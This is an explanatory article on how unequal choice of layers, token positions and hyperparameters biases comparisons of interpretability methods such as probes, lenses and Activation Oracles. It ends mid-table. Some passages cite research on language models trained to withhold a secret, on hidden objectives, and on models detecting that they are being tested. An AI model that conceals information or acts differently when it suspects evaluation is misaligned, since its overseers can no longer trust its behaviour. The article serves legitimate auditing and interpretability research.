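# Unequal choice of layers, token positions and hyperparameters when white-box interpretability methods are compared

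## The methods compared and the settings each one needs

White-box interpretability methods read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output text, to find out what the model represents. Researchers use them to look for information missing from the output, such as a secret the model has learned to withhold. Papers rank these methods against one another and against the simpler option of questioning the model. Researchers have to choose settings for each method, such as which layer and tokens to read or how to word a question. If one method is tested with the best of many settings and another with a default, the first may score higher because of its settings.

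### What there is to read

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that assign each token a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every entry in its vocabulary. It uses these scores to choose the next token.

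*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses $h_i^\ell$ for the vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$. A 40-layer model computes 8,000 of these vectors for a 200-token prompt, not counting averages or other combinations of them. A method's read position is the token or tokens whose vectors it receives.

### Probes, lenses and verbalizers

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a vector by a weight learned from labelled examples, sums the results and adds a constant. A high total counts as a sign that some property is present, such as the statement being true or the user being a woman. Because a vector has thousands of entries and the examples may be few, probe builders usually add regularization, a penalty on large weights that keeps the probe from fitting chance patterns in its training set. The strength of this penalty is a setting. Ghandeharioun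 and colleagues point out that probing works only for classes fixed in advance, and Anthropic adds in a post on activation reading that each new property requires a new probe.

Lenses need no classes. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes a vector from the middle of the stack and treats it as if it had already reached the top:

$$p_i^\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h_i^\ell)$$

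Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of vocabulary tokens, and it tends to be poor in early layers. A variant, the tuned lens, first fits a mapping from each layer's vectors to the final layer's. The Jacobian Lens is newer: *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a lay summary of that work. It is meant to pick out what a model is poised to put into words at a given point in its processing. (A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly.)

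Activation verbalizers produce sentences instead of scores. In a Patchscope, the researcher runs a model on a source prompt, copies one vector, and writes it over the vector at a chosen layer and position while a model processes a second prompt. If the second prompt is "Tell me facts about X", for example, the copied vector replaces the one at X. The method needs no training, but the researcher has to choose many settings. Ghandeharioun and colleagues list four for the source side (prompt, position, model and layer) and five for the reading side (prompt, position, model, layer, and a function that maps one model's vectors to the other's).

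Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, fine-tuned the reading model on activations paired with questions and answers. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this training addresses a weakness of Patchscopes, whose reading model receives inputs unlike those in its training. The same weakness appeared in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), where an untrained copy of the model produced nonsense when given activations from the middle layers.

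Two later designs build on this. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) widened the training to about a million examples, covering questions about a model's standing instructions, yes-or-no classification, and guessing the text just before or after the tokens read. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't use questions. One model describes an activation in words, a second model reconstructs the activation from the description, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The prompt is fixed, and the descriptions often get specifics wrong.

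Finally, black-box questioning uses no activations. The researcher asks the model directly or shows its text to another model. This is a serious competitor to white-box methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all the tasks they use to track their autoencoders' training. Wording matters here as well. In the secret-keeping tests that Karvonen and colleagues borrowed from earlier work, the best black-box method was to start a message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

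### One query to an Activation Oracle

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a film review is favourable. She runs the target model, the one under study, on the review and records the residual stream at layer 18 over three tokens. She then writes a prompt for the oracle, a fine-tuned copy of the target model. The prompt contains the layer number, three question marks as placeholder tokens and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?", but not the text of the review.

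The oracle starts to process this prompt like any other. After its second layer, the program changes the vector at each placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

In this formula, $v_i$ is the recorded vector and $h_i$ is the vector already in place. The fraction keeps only the direction of $v_i$, and the factor in front gives it the length of $h_i$, so vectors from any layer enter at a comparable size. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the oracle generates its answer word by word.

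Karvonen and colleagues add the recorded vector to the existing one at each placeholder. Pan and colleagues had replaced the existing vector, but when replacement was done after the second layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold in training. Karvonen and colleagues trained on activations from 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the target model's depth and used those from 50 per cent in their evaluations. One test expected a phrase of three to five words, but the oracle tended to reply in conversational sentences, so they had GPT-4.1 extract the phrase before scoring.

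### The settings side by side

| Method | Layer read | Injection layer | Read position | Regularization or learning rate | Prompt wording | Scoring rule | Labels required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | None | One token, or an average over several | Regularization strength | None | Threshold on the score | Examples of every property |
| Lens (logit, Jacobian) | Yes | None | Usually one token | None for the logit lens | None | Which vocabulary tokens count, and how high they must rank | None to read off tokens |
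| Patchscope | Yes | Yes | Yes | None, unless a mapping needs fitting | Second prompt | Match between generated text and correct answer | None |
| Activation Oracle | Yes, best near the layers used in training | Fixed in training | From one token to the whole sequence | Learning rate, in training | Question | Text match or grader | Question-answer pairs in training, none for a new property |
| Natural language autoencoder | Fixed in training | Input embedding | Which tokens to explain | Several, in training | Fixed in training | Grader, and how many explanations must pass | None in the main objective |
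| Black-box questioning | None | None | None | None | Question, and any opening words supplied | Text match or grader | None |

The settings in the scoring column affect results. To decide whether a model suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain 50 random tokens of its response and count the whole transcript as positive if a grader flags any of the 50 explanations. Under that rule, explaining more tokens can raise the number of positive transcripts but never lower it.

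The methods need different numbers of settings, so "the same treatment" has no obvious meaning. Letting every method try 30 layers does nothing for black-box questioning. If each method gets 20 configurations (full sets of choices), a probe might use them to try five layers with four regularization strengths, while a questioner would write 20 questions. Equal computing time would allow very different amounts of tuning, since refitting a probe usually takes seconds or minutes, but training one Activation Oracle for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, took Karvonen and colleagues about 10 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. Requiring every method to read the same layer can put an oracle at a disadvantage, because it does worse at depths far from those it trained on, whereas a probe is fitted afresh at each layer.

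### Splits and scores

Machine-learning researchers split labelled data into three sets. They fit a method's weights on the training set, choose among configurations on the validation set, and score the chosen configuration on the test set, ideally only once. With 1,000 labelled statements, a researcher might fit twelve probes on 600, compare them on another 200, and report the best probe's score on the last 200. Verbalizers can be evaluated in the same way. For each secret-keeping task, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two oracle questions and chose between them on a separate set of validation prompts.

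Many comparisons report AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC needs no threshold, so a probe has one fewer setting to choose. AUC suits verbalizers less well because a plain yes or no has no gradations. Researchers must decide whether to use the answer itself or the probability that the model assigned to the word "yes".

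### Three forms of selection asymmetry

Selection asymmetry is a difference between the compared methods in how someone chose their configurations.

A comparison is most plainly unequal when one method has more configurations to choose from. This advantage does not always go to the newer method. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracle with the Activation Difference Lens, an existing tool for describing how fine-tuning has changed a model. The older tool's steering strength was tuned over roughly 100 trial runs, while the oracle was given a single question that nobody revised. Both averaged 2 out of 5, but that was about the highest score these particular models allowed, so the tie is little evidence about either method.

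Researchers sometimes also choose settings using the same data that they later use for scoring. Karvonen and colleagues compared six learning rates on evaluation tasks whose results they also report, then used one rate for all their open-model experiments. For the version built on Claude Haiku 3.5, they used validation data and held-out tasks that are not among the reported results, which is safer. Choosing the rate on reported tasks probably did little harm here, because the fully trained oracle performed about equally well at every rate but the highest.

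A researcher may also use labels to choose the settings for one method but not the other. A logit lens uses no labels, but a researcher who tries it at every layer and keeps the layer that best recovers the known answers has used them. If that lens is compared with a verbalizer left at its default layer, the lens has had a kind of supervision that the table above does not show. An auditor who suspects a hidden objective has no answer key, and Karvonen and colleagues concede that searching over token positions may be difficult under those conditions. A score that depends on such a search therefore overstates what the auditor would get.

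Choosing the layer, token position or hyperparameters can raise a reported score in two ways. The first is a tuning gain, which persists on new data. For example, if a property is clearest at layer 14 of a model and blurred at the default layer, 20, a probe will work better at layer 14. The second is selection optimism, which disappears on new data. If all the layers are equally good and the test has only 50 examples, some layer will still score highest by luck, and that luck is included in the reported score. A best-of-many score usually contains some of each, and readers can't tell how much from the score alone.

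Optimistic scores and unequal tuning need different remedies. Scoring the winner on fresh data removes the optimistic bias, but the comparison is still unfair if a baseline was tested only at layer 20 when layer 14 might have worked better.

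## How reporting the best of many settings raises a score

A test set is a sample, so a probe that gets 70 per cent of 200 statements right would probably score slightly differently on another 200 of the same kind. This variation produces selection optimism when a researcher reports the best of many configurations, and a short calculation shows how much.

### Why the highest score is too high on average

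Write the observed score of configuration $i$ as

$$X_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the true score, meaning the configuration's average over unlimited fresh test items, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error from testing on only these items. The error averages zero, so the measured score of a configuration fixed in advance is right on average. Let $s$ be the error's standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, and let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two configurations (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together).

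Suppose first that there are two configurations with the same true score $\mu$. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

$$\max(X_1, X_2) = \frac{X_1 + X_2}{2} + \frac{|X_1 - X_2|}{2}$$

The first term equals $\mu$ on average. The second term is never negative, so it can only raise the result. If the errors are normally distributed, it adds $s\sqrt{(1-r)/\pi}$ on average, or about $0.56\,s$ when the errors are uncorrelated ($r = 0$). At $r = 1$ it adds nothing, because the two configurations always get the same score.

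With $k$ configurations, the excess has a simple ceiling. Take any positive number $\lambda$. The exponential function curves upward, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, and the largest of $k$ positive numbers is at most their sum. For normal errors this gives

$$e^{\lambda E[\max_i \varepsilon_i]} \;\le\; E\!\left[e^{\lambda \max_i \varepsilon_i}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} E\!\left[e^{\lambda \varepsilon_i}\right] = k\, e^{\lambda^2 s^2/2}$$

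Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ leaves $E[\max_i \varepsilon_i] \le \ln k/\lambda + \lambda s^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln k}/s$, where it becomes

$$E[\max_i \varepsilon_i] \le s\sqrt{2 \ln k}$$

The ceiling rises slowly with the number of configurations. Going from 20 to 400 raises it by only 41 per cent.

Correlation lowers the excess. Split each error into a part that all configurations share and a part of its own:

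$$\varepsilon_i = s\left(\sqrt{r}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-r}\,Z_i\right)$$

where the $Z$s are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The shared part, $Z_0$, might reflect a test set with unusually easy items. It moves every score by the same amount, has no influence on which configuration comes first, and averages zero. Only the separate parts matter, so the expected excess is $s\sqrt{1-r}\;m_k$, where $m_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ independent standard normal draws. The ceiling shrinks by the same factor, $\sqrt{1-r}$.

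True scores usually differ too. If a researcher replaces the default configuration, 0, with the apparent winner, $w$, her reported score exceeds the default's true score by

$$X_w - \mu_0 = \underbrace{(\mu_w - \mu_0)}_{\text{tuning gain}} + \underbrace{(X_w - \mu_w)}_{\text{selection optimism}}$$

When one configuration is far better than the rest, it scores highest on almost any test set, so the error in its measured score averages close to zero. The highest score overstates true performance most when all the configurations are equally good.

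### An example with 200 test items

Suppose every configuration of a method has a true accuracy of 70 per cent. With 200 test items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $s = \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/200} = 0.032$, or 3.2 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 20 independent configurations will score about 76 per cent on average, 6 points above its true accuracy.

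Real configurations are seldom independent, because they are tested on the same items and tend to fail on the same ones. At $r = 0.8$, two configurations have different outcomes (one right, one wrong) on only about 17 of the 200 items, and the expected excess is 2.7 points. The table gives the excess in percentage points for other numbers of configurations.

| Configurations tried | Ceiling for independent errors | Expected excess, independent errors | Expected excess, $r = 0.8$ |
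|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 3.6 |

If the researcher scores a rival method at only one configuration, and its true accuracy is also 70 per cent, it will trail the best of the first method's 20 configurations by 6 points on average. The gap falls to 2.7 points if the rival's errors have the same correlation of 0.8 with the others. With or without this correlation, each of the 21 configurations is equally likely to score highest, so the rival comes first in only one comparison in 21 on average, ignoring ties.

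A significance test doesn't help if it doesn't account for the search over settings. In this example, a standard test of the difference between two accuracies, set to wrongly find the searched method better in 1 of 40 comparisons, would do so in about 1 of 5.

Using more test items reduces the overestimate. Quadrupling their number halves $s$, and with 5,000 items the best score from 20 independent configurations would be only 1.2 points too high.

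Statisticians studied this problem well before activation verbalizers existed. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, used cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting a classifier on part of the data and testing it on the rest. They chose the settings with the lowest cross-validation error and found that this error underestimated the error on independent data, because the lowest of many noisy errors is too low for the same reason that the highest of many noisy scores is too high.

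In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed that low variance in the score used to choose settings is at least as important as lack of bias, because a noisy score lets the choice of settings overfit, just as training can. Their point concerns $s$ in the formula above.

Comparing methods can add a second round of selection. Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix separate the bias from tuning one classifier from the bias of then picking the best of several. A researcher who tunes five methods and reports the winner has picked the highest of five scores, each already the highest among that method's settings. Bernau and colleagues call nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning inside each training portion, the standard way to avoid the first bias, and they suggest correcting the second as well.

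### When the bias cancels

In a comparison, the difference between two scores matters more than either score. If methods A and B each have equally good configurations, the expected difference between their best scores is

$$\mu_A - \mu_B + s_A\sqrt{1-r_A}\,m_{k_A} - s_B\sqrt{1-r_B}\,m_{k_B}$$

If both methods have the same number of configurations, noise and correlation, the last two terms cancel. Both scores are too high, but the difference between them is right on average.

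A method tried in more configurations gains more from reporting its best score. In the example, a method with 20 independent configurations gains 2.3 points more than a method with five. A method also gains more if its scores are noisier. Activation Oracles are slower to run than probes, so a researcher might score an oracle on only 50 of the 200 items. That would double $s$, and the best of 20 independent oracle configurations would then be 12 points too high, compared with 6 for the probe.

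The bias can remain even when both methods have 20 configurations and the same test items. Suppose the probe's configurations are neighbouring layers with errors correlated at 0.95, while the oracle's are differently worded questions with errors correlated at 0.5 (both figures are invented for illustration). The probe's best score would be 1.4 points too high and the oracle's 4.3. The bias also depends on how much the configurations differ in true quality. If one layer were 15 points better than the other 19, there would be almost no inflation in the probe's best score, but the oracle's would still be 4.3 points too high if its 20 questions were equally good.

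Counting the settings tried for each method is only a rough check on fairness. A selection-matched control, in which an uninformative version of a method is tried with the same choice of settings, can more directly measure the bias from picking the best one.

### What researchers measured when choosing a layer

The largest measured effects come from probes on models of brain recordings. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, tested six neural networks for electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity at the scalp. They kept each network's weights fixed, fitted a linear probe at every internal stage and chose the stage to report in two ways: by test score and by validation score. They defined the selection penalty as

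$$\pi = \max_j M_j^{\text{test}} - M_{v}^{\text{test}}$$

where $M_j^{\text{test}}$ is the test score at stage $j$ and $v$ is the stage with the best validation score. They measured it for all six networks, both pretrained and with random weights, on three datasets. Over these 36 cases the penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. (The scores are AUCs on two datasets and accuracies on the third.)

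The penalty affected the common claim that an intermediate layer represents a property better than the final one. If a researcher picks the best layer by test score and the final layer is among the candidates, the chosen layer can never score below the final one. In 9 of the 36 cases, Jeon and colleagues found that the chosen layer led the final one when they chose by test score but trailed it by more than 0.01 when they chose by validation score. For the LuMamba network, on a dataset for detecting Alzheimer's disease, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139.

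The intermediate layer kept its lead in 11 cases. The largest lead, 0.202, was for the network the researchers had built themselves, on a task of recognizing imagined movements. The same network with random weights had a lead of 0.183, so most of the lead came from the network's design rather than from what it had learned. The researchers had also used this dataset while developing the network, and choosing the layer on validation data can't correct for that earlier selection.

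The penalty was largest on the smallest test set. It averaged 0.075 on the Alzheimer's dataset, which has 159 five-second test recordings, 0.016 on a dataset with 1,152 and 0.011 on one with 2,600. This fits the formula, although the datasets also differ in task and metric. The 159 recordings came from four people, and recordings of the same person resemble each other, so the effective sample was smaller than 159. Luck may not explain all of the penalty. On the dataset with 1,152 test recordings, the validation data came from two people and the test data from two others, whose signals might be clearest at a different layer.

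Choosing the setting on validation data keeps the choice from inflating the reported score, but the choice is still noisy. On the Alzheimer's dataset, two runs of the same comparison picked different layers because the layers' validation scores were nearly tied. The measured benefit of pretraining was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other.

Jeon and colleagues also measured the gain from tuning when training whole networks. Choosing each network's learning rate from three values by validation loss raised the test score by an average of 0.031 over the shared default. The change ranged from −0.019 to +0.148 across 15 pairs of network and dataset, with one training run for each. In this study, a poor default could lower a method's score about as much as choosing the layer on the test set could raise it.

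Reporting the best layer inflated scores less in a study of language-model probes that used more test items. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, tested whether probes could recover facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter, from the activations of 16 models. They used 11 tasks with about 800 examples each and probed 12 evenly spaced layers. In the main analysis, they divided the examples into three parts and chose the layer for each part by accuracy on the other two. The highest accuracy over all layers exceeded the accuracy measured this way by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

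The formula gives figures of the same order. At an accuracy of 85 per cent on 800 items, the score of the best of 12 equally good layers would be 2.1 points too high if the layers' errors were independent and 0.9 points too high if their correlation were 0.8. The measured optimism may be slightly too small because, as Acharya and colleagues acknowledge, the probes they used to choose a layer for one part had been trained partly on that part.

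They were studying whether larger models encode more about spelling, and their preliminary analysis probed every fourth layer, which left more layers to choose from in deeper models. If optimism had grown with depth, some of the apparent effect of size would have been an artefact. Before seeing the final data, the researchers decided to restate their early results if mean optimism exceeded 0.03 and its correlation with depth exceeded 0.5. Neither value exceeded its threshold, and most of the correlations with depth were negative.

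A third study, Carmichael's *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), compared scores on validation and test data. It measured how well a linear probe could detect a language model's prediction errors beyond what the model's own confidence revealed. Carmichael trained one probe at every layer to find up to five candidate layers, trained seven more at each candidate with new random starting weights, and reported the highest seven-probe average. The new starting weights guard against choosing a layer because its first probe had a lucky start, but the highest average could still be partly due to chance features of the validation text, because all the probes were scored on the same validation split.

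The choice of text appears to have had little effect on the scores. For 12 models with a separate test split, the validation and test scores differed by 4.3 per cent on average, ignoring direction, and the ranking stayed the same. If picking the best setting had inflated the validation scores, they would be higher than the test scores in most models. Carmichael gives both scores at the same layer for seven models, and the test score was higher in four and lower in three. The biggest fall was from 0.216 to 0.174, for Gemma 3 1B. Differences of this size are much too small to explain his main contrast, between 0.263 for one three-billion-parameter model and 0.091 for another.

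### When every model is tuned on the test set

Researchers tune on the test set even though textbooks forbid it. They often do so because a benchmark's official test labels are secret, so they have to use its validation split for both tuning and testing. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effects of this practice in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. Their results suggest that warnings about it are often exaggerated.

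They used two image benchmarks, MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10, and three language tasks: RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). For each benchmark they took eight models and made 30 runs per model. In each run they

1. drew new training, validation and test sets from the available data, with the last two equal in size;
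2. picked 30 configurations at random, varying settings such as the learning rate and the random starting weights;
3. trained a model with each configuration and scored it on both the validation and the test set;
4. chose one winner by validation score and another by test score.

The experiment covered 36,000 trained models. Fregonara and colleagues report the gap between the test score of the configuration chosen on the test set and that of the configuration chosen on the validation set. The two sets are the same size and come from the same data, so choosing on either is equally likely to find a truly good configuration. The gap therefore equals the selection optimism on average.

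| Benchmark | Test items (approx.) | Average gap, in points | Formula for 30 equally good, independent configurations | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 48% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 26% |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 13% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 20% |

The gap was statistically significant for all 40 pairs of model and benchmark. On four of the benchmarks, about three configurations were enough to reach significance. But the gaps were small. In 35 of the 40 pairs, the average gap was less than the standard deviation of the validation-tuned score across runs. The gaps were also between a quarter and a half of what the formula gives for equally good, independent configurations, as expected when errors overlap and some configurations are truly better.

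Many runs had no gap, nearly always because both rules had picked the same configuration. Fregonara and colleagues checked whether this happened only because the search was small. With 100 configurations and 10,000 test items, one MNIST-1D model still had no gap in 16 of 30 runs.

The team also tested the CIFAR-10 winners on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images of the same kind. The validation-chosen winners averaged 86.16 per cent and the test-chosen winners 86.12. The advantage of choosing on the test set had disappeared, as expected of an advantage that comes from selection optimism.

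The eight models ranked almost the same under both rules. Their order was identical on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and RTE. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of neighbouring models swapped places, and those pairs had been only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart. The top model on each benchmark was the same under both rules. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning all models on the test set may not invalidate a comparison, and they encourage researchers to report such tuning openly.

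This is good evidence about comparisons that treat every method the same. Each model on a benchmark had 30 configurations, drawn from the same ranges and scored on test sets of the same size, so most of the inflation from test-set tuning cancelled out between models. It did not cancel completely. On RTE, for example, the strongest model gained 1.26 points and the weakest gained 2.81, but they were almost 15 points apart, so their order did not change.

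A comparison between a probe and an oracle is less balanced than one between two image classifiers, because the probe and the oracle have different numbers and kinds of settings. The search procedure also matters. Fregonara and colleagues picked configurations at random and note that search methods that learn from earlier results, including tuning by hand, could produce larger gaps. Tuning by hand includes rewriting an oracle's question after reading its wrong answers.

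### When only one model is tuned on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues state that comparing a test-tuned model with a validation-tuned one favours the first. The table lists their published accuracies for the top two models on each benchmark and shows how much the comparison could change if only the runner-up had been tuned on the test set.

| Benchmark | Leader, tuned on validation | Runner-up, tuned on validation | Runner-up, tuned on test | New leader? |
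|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 64.59 | 64.25 | 64.96 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.36 | 94.68 | 94.79 | No |
| RTE | 73.62 | 73.08 | 74.65 | Yes |
| MRPC | 86.23 | 85.96 | 87.13 | Yes |
| CoLA | 86.22 | 84.97 | 85.54 | No |

If only a lower-placed model had been tuned on the test set, the winner would change on three of the five benchmarks. On MNIST-1D, even the third-placed model would win, with 64.75 per cent. The original leads on these three benchmarks were about half a point or less, so none of the overtaken models had been clearly better. The leads on CIFAR-10 and CoLA would remain because they were larger than the gain from test-set tuning.

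Even this calculation is generous to the untreated side, because the leader could still use a validation set to choose among 30 configurations. In many comparisons, the rival gets only one default configuration, so it does not get the gain from tuning either. Fregonara and colleagues did not test that situation, but they cite earlier work on image classification with little data, in which a baseline beat several specialized methods after researchers tuned its learning rate, weight decay and batch size on a validation split.

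## Choosing the layer

Even using the same layer for every method can favour some methods over others, just as searching more layers for some methods than for others can.

### Why methods work best at different depths

Layers differ in what information they contain and in how they encode it. Differences in encoding affect some methods much more than others. Suppose two layers contain exactly the same information, but each vector at the second is a rotated version, $h' = Rh$, of the one at the first. (The matrix $R$ changes a vector's direction but not its length.) If a probe with weights $w$ works at the first layer, a probe with weights $Rw$ works equally well at the second:

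$$(Rw)^\top (Rh) = w^\top R^\top R\, h = w^\top h$$

Both probes give every example the same score, and their weight vectors have the same length, so the usual penalty on squared weights is the same for both. Refitting the probe at each layer therefore removes the effect of the rotation. The logit lens can't adapt this way because it multiplies by the same unembedding matrix at every layer, and $W_U R h$ may rank the vocabulary very differently from $W_U h$. An activation verbalizer's weights are also fixed after training, so it works best on encodings like those it trained on.

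Real layers differ by more than a rotation, but the example shows what each method needs. A probe needs the property to be linearly present, in any direction. A lens needs the property to be encoded in a form close to the output vocabulary, which usually means using a late layer. A verbalizer needs a layer similar to the ones it was trained on.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how well the logit lens, the tuned lens and a Patchscope could recover a model's next-token prediction from the vectors at each layer. Across four models, all three methods did badly in the first 10 layers, where the tuned lens was slightly ahead. From layer 10 upwards, the Patchscope was consistently best, with its largest advantage in layers 18 to 22.

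They also compared a Patchscope with a logistic-regression probe, a common kind of linear probe, at extracting facts about a named subject. The Patchscope did better in early layers and at least as well in the middle ones, and nearly all the cases where it did worse were in later layers. They attribute this to later vectors shifting towards predicting the next token, which makes other facts less accessible to the model's remaining computation. A researcher who had made both methods read the same layer could have ranked either one first, depending on whether that layer was early or late.

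The best layer also depends on the task and the model. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to separate test prompts from real use. Their four best probes were at layers 23 and 24, but they chose each layer using the same data they used to report its AUC.

### Which layers an Activation Oracle can read

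An Activation Oracle can receive vectors from any layer, including layers it was not trained on. Karvonen and colleagues varied the layer at test time. On classification questions, accuracy was fairly steady across the three training depths (25, 50 and 75 per cent). It was also high at 33 and 66 per cent, but much lower at 0 and 10 per cent.

The researchers give two likely causes for the oracle's poor results in early layers: these layers contain less relevant information, and they differ from the layers used in training. A probe fitted at 10 per cent depth could help separate the two. If the probe also failed, the information would probably be missing or not yet in linear form. If it succeeded, the oracle's training would be the more likely problem, and a comparison at that layer would put the oracle at a disadvantage that had little to do with how well it reads activations in general.

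The oracle did worse at 75 per cent depth than at 50 per cent on the three secret-keeping tasks. The training data included both depths, so unfamiliarity with the layer can't explain the drop. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the layer may matter more for tasks unlike those in training. Pan and colleagues had already found that 50 per cent worked best, so Karvonen and colleagues did not have to search for their default depth on their own tests.

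The injection layer can also matter. Pan and colleagues had found the first layer best. Karvonen and colleagues compared injecting after the first layer with injecting after the second, and saw no difference in training loss for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.3-70B, injecting after the second layer gave about 10 per cent lower loss, and injecting after the first lowered scores by 1 to 11 per cent on three evaluations. The largest reported difference was in recovering a hidden instruction, where the oracle beat the best earlier white-box method by only 59 per cent to 52. On that task, the injection layer mattered about as much as the difference between methods.

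They used the second layer for all their open models, partly because of these evaluation results. The training loss also supported this choice, which makes a lucky choice less likely. They used the same layer for the more narrowly trained baseline oracle, so the two oracles were treated equally in this respect.

### A layer sweep on AObench

Testing a trained oracle at another layer requires only new queries. Finding the best layer to train on takes much more compute, because it means training a new oracle for each candidate. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) ran such a search in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They suspected that the original training depths were not ideal because they believed most features of interest are found at 55 to 80 per cent of a model's depth.

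They scored the oracles on AObench, a set of 11 evaluations they built. Its tasks include naming a secret word, detecting flattery and predicting whether a model is about to revise its reasoning. The scores are adjusted for chance, so guessing scores about zero. They trained every oracle in the sweep on 50 million tokens with the same learning rate, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

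Performance peaked at layer 22, about 62 per cent of the way through the model. Layer 22 scored 0.025 higher than layer 18, the halfway point, and an oracle that read layers 21 to 25 together scored 0.05 higher than layer 18. These gains are noticeable but modest compared with the original training recipe's score of 0.244. Replacing one of the original training datasets with a new question-and-answer set raised the score by 0.066, more than either change of layer.

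Bauer and colleagues used AObench both to find the peak and to report the gain, and their paper describes no separate data for choosing the layer. The gain may therefore be somewhat inflated by the choice of layer. The three seeds don't rule this out, because every run used the same test items. Still, the peak was in the range the researchers had expected, which makes it more credible than an isolated peak elsewhere. They advise training at about 65 per cent depth but note that the best depth may differ between models and applications.

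The five-layer result partly reflects the amount of input. An oracle that reads five layers receives five vectors for every token, which lengthens its prompts and can slow training. If a researcher compared this oracle with a probe that read only layer 22, the oracle would have more information as well as a better-tuned setting. The researcher could address the difference in information by letting the probe read the same five layers, with their vectors joined end to end.

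Unequal tuning is likely because searching over layers takes much longer for an oracle than for a probe. One pass through the target model produces the vectors for every layer, so refitting a probe at each layer is quick. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B on 65 million tokens in 10 hours. At that rate, training one on 50 million tokens at each of the model's 36 layers, with three seeds per layer, would take about 830 hours. For Llama-3.3-70B, one oracle took 90 hours to train on H200 chips, so a single run for each of the 80 layers would take 7,200 hours.

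Researchers can therefore easily give a probe its best layer while leaving the oracle at its default, which favours the baseline if the oracle is the new method. Short training runs might be enough to rule out poor layers for the oracle using less compute, since Bauer and colleagues saw most of the improvement on their evaluations within the first tenth of training.

### When changing the layer changes the test

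In some experiments, researchers alter the activations before testing what a method can read from them, so the layer they alter is part of the test. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model can tell which part of its own processing someone has disturbed. The paper's main model was OLMo 3 32B, which has 64 layers.

The model read nine short numbered sentences. While it did so, the researchers added the same vector to the residual stream at every word of one sentence:

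$$h_t^{(L)} \leftarrow h_t^{(L)} + \alpha\, r_L\, \hat v$$

Here $L$ is the injection layer and $\hat v$ is a direction of length 1, either random or associated with a concept such as volcanoes. $r_L$ is the typical length of a vector at that layer, and $\alpha$ is the strength, so at $\alpha = 4$ the added vector is four times as long as a typical one. The researchers then asked the model which sentence had been altered and took its highest-scoring digit as the answer. They also trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the vector at the last token. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

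With $\alpha = 4$ and the probe reading layer 24, the results depended strongly on the injection layer:

| Injection layer | Linear probe | Model's own answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% | 45.4 |
| 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% | 9.5 |

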